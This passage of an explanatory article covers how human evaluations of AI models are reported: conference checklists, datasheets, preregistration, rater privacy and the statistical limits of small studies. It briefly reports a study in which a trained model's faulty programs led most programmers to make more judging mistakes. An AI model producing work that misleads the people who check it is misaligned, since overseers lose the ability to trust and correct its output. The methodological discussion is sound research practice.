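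### Do checklists change what researchers do?

There is little direct evidence that researchers act on the concerns listed in conference checklists. Dhar and colleagues measured which concerns the checklists mention, and they point out that this doesn't show whether researchers act on them.

Including a question on a checklist hasn't been enough to make papers routinely report raters' instructions and pay. The computational linguistics checklist has items on both, but in Mei and colleagues' survey of papers from the same group of conferences, only about half included the instructions and 29% mentioned pay. Some papers that didn't mention pay may have used unpaid raters, and some authors may have put details on the checklist that they left out of the paper. Reporting might also have been worse without a checklist.

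Mei and colleagues give no figures, but they say that authors complete checklists without outside validation and that reviewers rarely audit them. This is likely one reason for the gap between the checklist and the papers.

Even careful researchers make mistakes that a checklist can't catch. For example, the sample paragraph by Mei's team gives agreement of 0.25 to 0.3 on multiple-choice questions, but their methods section gives 0.46 and 0.52. A reviewer using a checklist would tick "agreement reported" with either set of figures.

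Datasheets have worked better for repeating studies. Teams in ReproNLP used them to give each repeat the same design as the original. Some results still differed widely, so recording a study's design doesn't make its result reliable, but it makes it easier to rule out a change of method as the cause.

Attention to statistics may even have declined. None of the 80 papers from 2022 to 2024 that Dhar and colleagues reviewed addressed the reliability of statistical tests or the choice of significance thresholds and sample sizes. Their review wasn't exhaustive, so they may have missed papers that did.

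### What preregistration can and can't fix

To preregister a study, researchers publish a dated plan before they collect the data. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 questions for human evaluations, taken from an early version of the datasheet. They include how researchers will select outputs and process responses, and most can be answered in advance. Belz and Thomson likewise recommend completing the datasheet before the experiment and changing it only for unforeseen events, such as a rater dropping out.

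For a study like the one by Wen and colleagues, the plan should fix at least these choices:

- the main result, such as the false positive rate on items that both models get wrong
- whether "unsure" counts as a rejection
- the accuracy below which a rater will be removed
- the test, and whether it treats raters, items or both as samples
- when data collection will stop, and what would justify adding more items

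Each of these choices can change the result. For example, researchers could reasonably count "unsure" as a rejection or leave those judgments out. Readers of an unregistered study can't tell whether the researchers made these choices before or after seeing the data.

A study can follow its preregistered plan exactly and still use a flawed test. Researchers also need room to follow up on surprising results. An unplanned analysis can be the most interesting part of a paper, but the researchers should label it as unplanned and report how many other analyses they tried.

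Nobody seems to have compared preregistered human evaluations of AI models with unregistered ones, so we don't know how much preregistration improves them. The case for it is that it lets readers see which decisions the team made in advance. It also takes little extra work when the team would have had to make the same decisions a week later.

### Cost, privacy and speed

Shimorina and Belz (2022), who created the datasheet, say that completing it takes substantial work. Belz and Thomson reply that it takes much less effort after the first time, and their online tool can turn a completed form into an appendix. Small teams do complete it. For example, *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025), a test of Quebec French grammar, includes a datasheet for a study in which 12 students judged 1,761 pairs of sentences.

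The minimum report should take even less work, because most of it consists of counts that researchers need for their own analysis. Raters in the study by Wen and colleagues worked for about 150 hours, and filling the gaps described in the paragraph above would probably have taken the researchers a few hours at most. Treating both raters and items as samples can take more work, since a study may need many more raters to get a useful answer. A claim about people in general requires this, but a team that can't recruit enough raters can make a narrower claim.

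Privacy is a better reason to withhold some data. Replacing account names with random codes may not protect raters if they are, for example, ten students from the same university. Classmates might recognize one of them by age, field of study and working hours, and then see how many mistakes that person made. Raters' written comments can identify them too. Researchers can leave out comments and personal details, give the order of judgments instead of exact times, and ask raters before the study starts for consent to publish the rest.

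If even that is too risky, a table of the number of judgments and mistakes each rater made for each model would still help. From its 35 rows, readers could repeat a paired test, see whether one person accounts for much of the result, and count the raters who had no change. To check the effect of the items, they would also need a similar table by item.

Speed matters most to companies, which may compare a new version of a model every few days. Mei and colleagues accept that these teams may reasonably put speed ahead of thorough reporting, but want basic documentation whenever people judge the outputs. It is sensible to expect thorough reporting once a result is published. If a team uses 40 quick ratings to choose between two drafts of a model and chooses wrongly, most of the harm falls on the team itself. Once the company tells customers that people prefer the new model, others rely on the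 result and need to be able to check it. A company that runs the same kind of study every week can also have its software produce the counts and intervals automatically.

### What can a small study claim?

A small study can show that something happens. If one experienced programmer tests a faulty program for ten minutes and declares it correct, the program can fool an experienced programmer. But we can't infer from one case how often this happens, or whether training made it more common.

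A small study can also limit its claim to its own raters. "Our three editors preferred model A on these 50 articles" is a fact about the study and needs no statistics.

Extending the claim to other editors is harder. If all three editors prefer model A, the 95% interval for the share of similar editors who would prefer it runs from 29% to 100%, so most might prefer model B. If six editors all prefer A, the lower end rises to 54%, just enough to conclude that a majority would probably prefer A. This assumes that the six resemble a random sample of the editors the claim covers and that they judged independently.

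The direction of a difference is easier to establish than its size. In the study by Wen and colleagues, nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes on the trained model's programs. If similar programmers judged the two models in the same way, we could expect between 56% and almost 100% of them to make more mistakes on the trained model's programs. The study therefore supports the claim that this model was harder for most such programmers to judge, but not a precise figure for how much harder, because the interval for the average increase in mistakes runs from about 0 to 29 points.

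Detecting a large difference takes fewer participants than detecting a small one, so a small study may be enough when one model is clearly better. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the models are equal, but researchers can still publish the confidence interval and the individual ratings so that other teams can combine them with their own.
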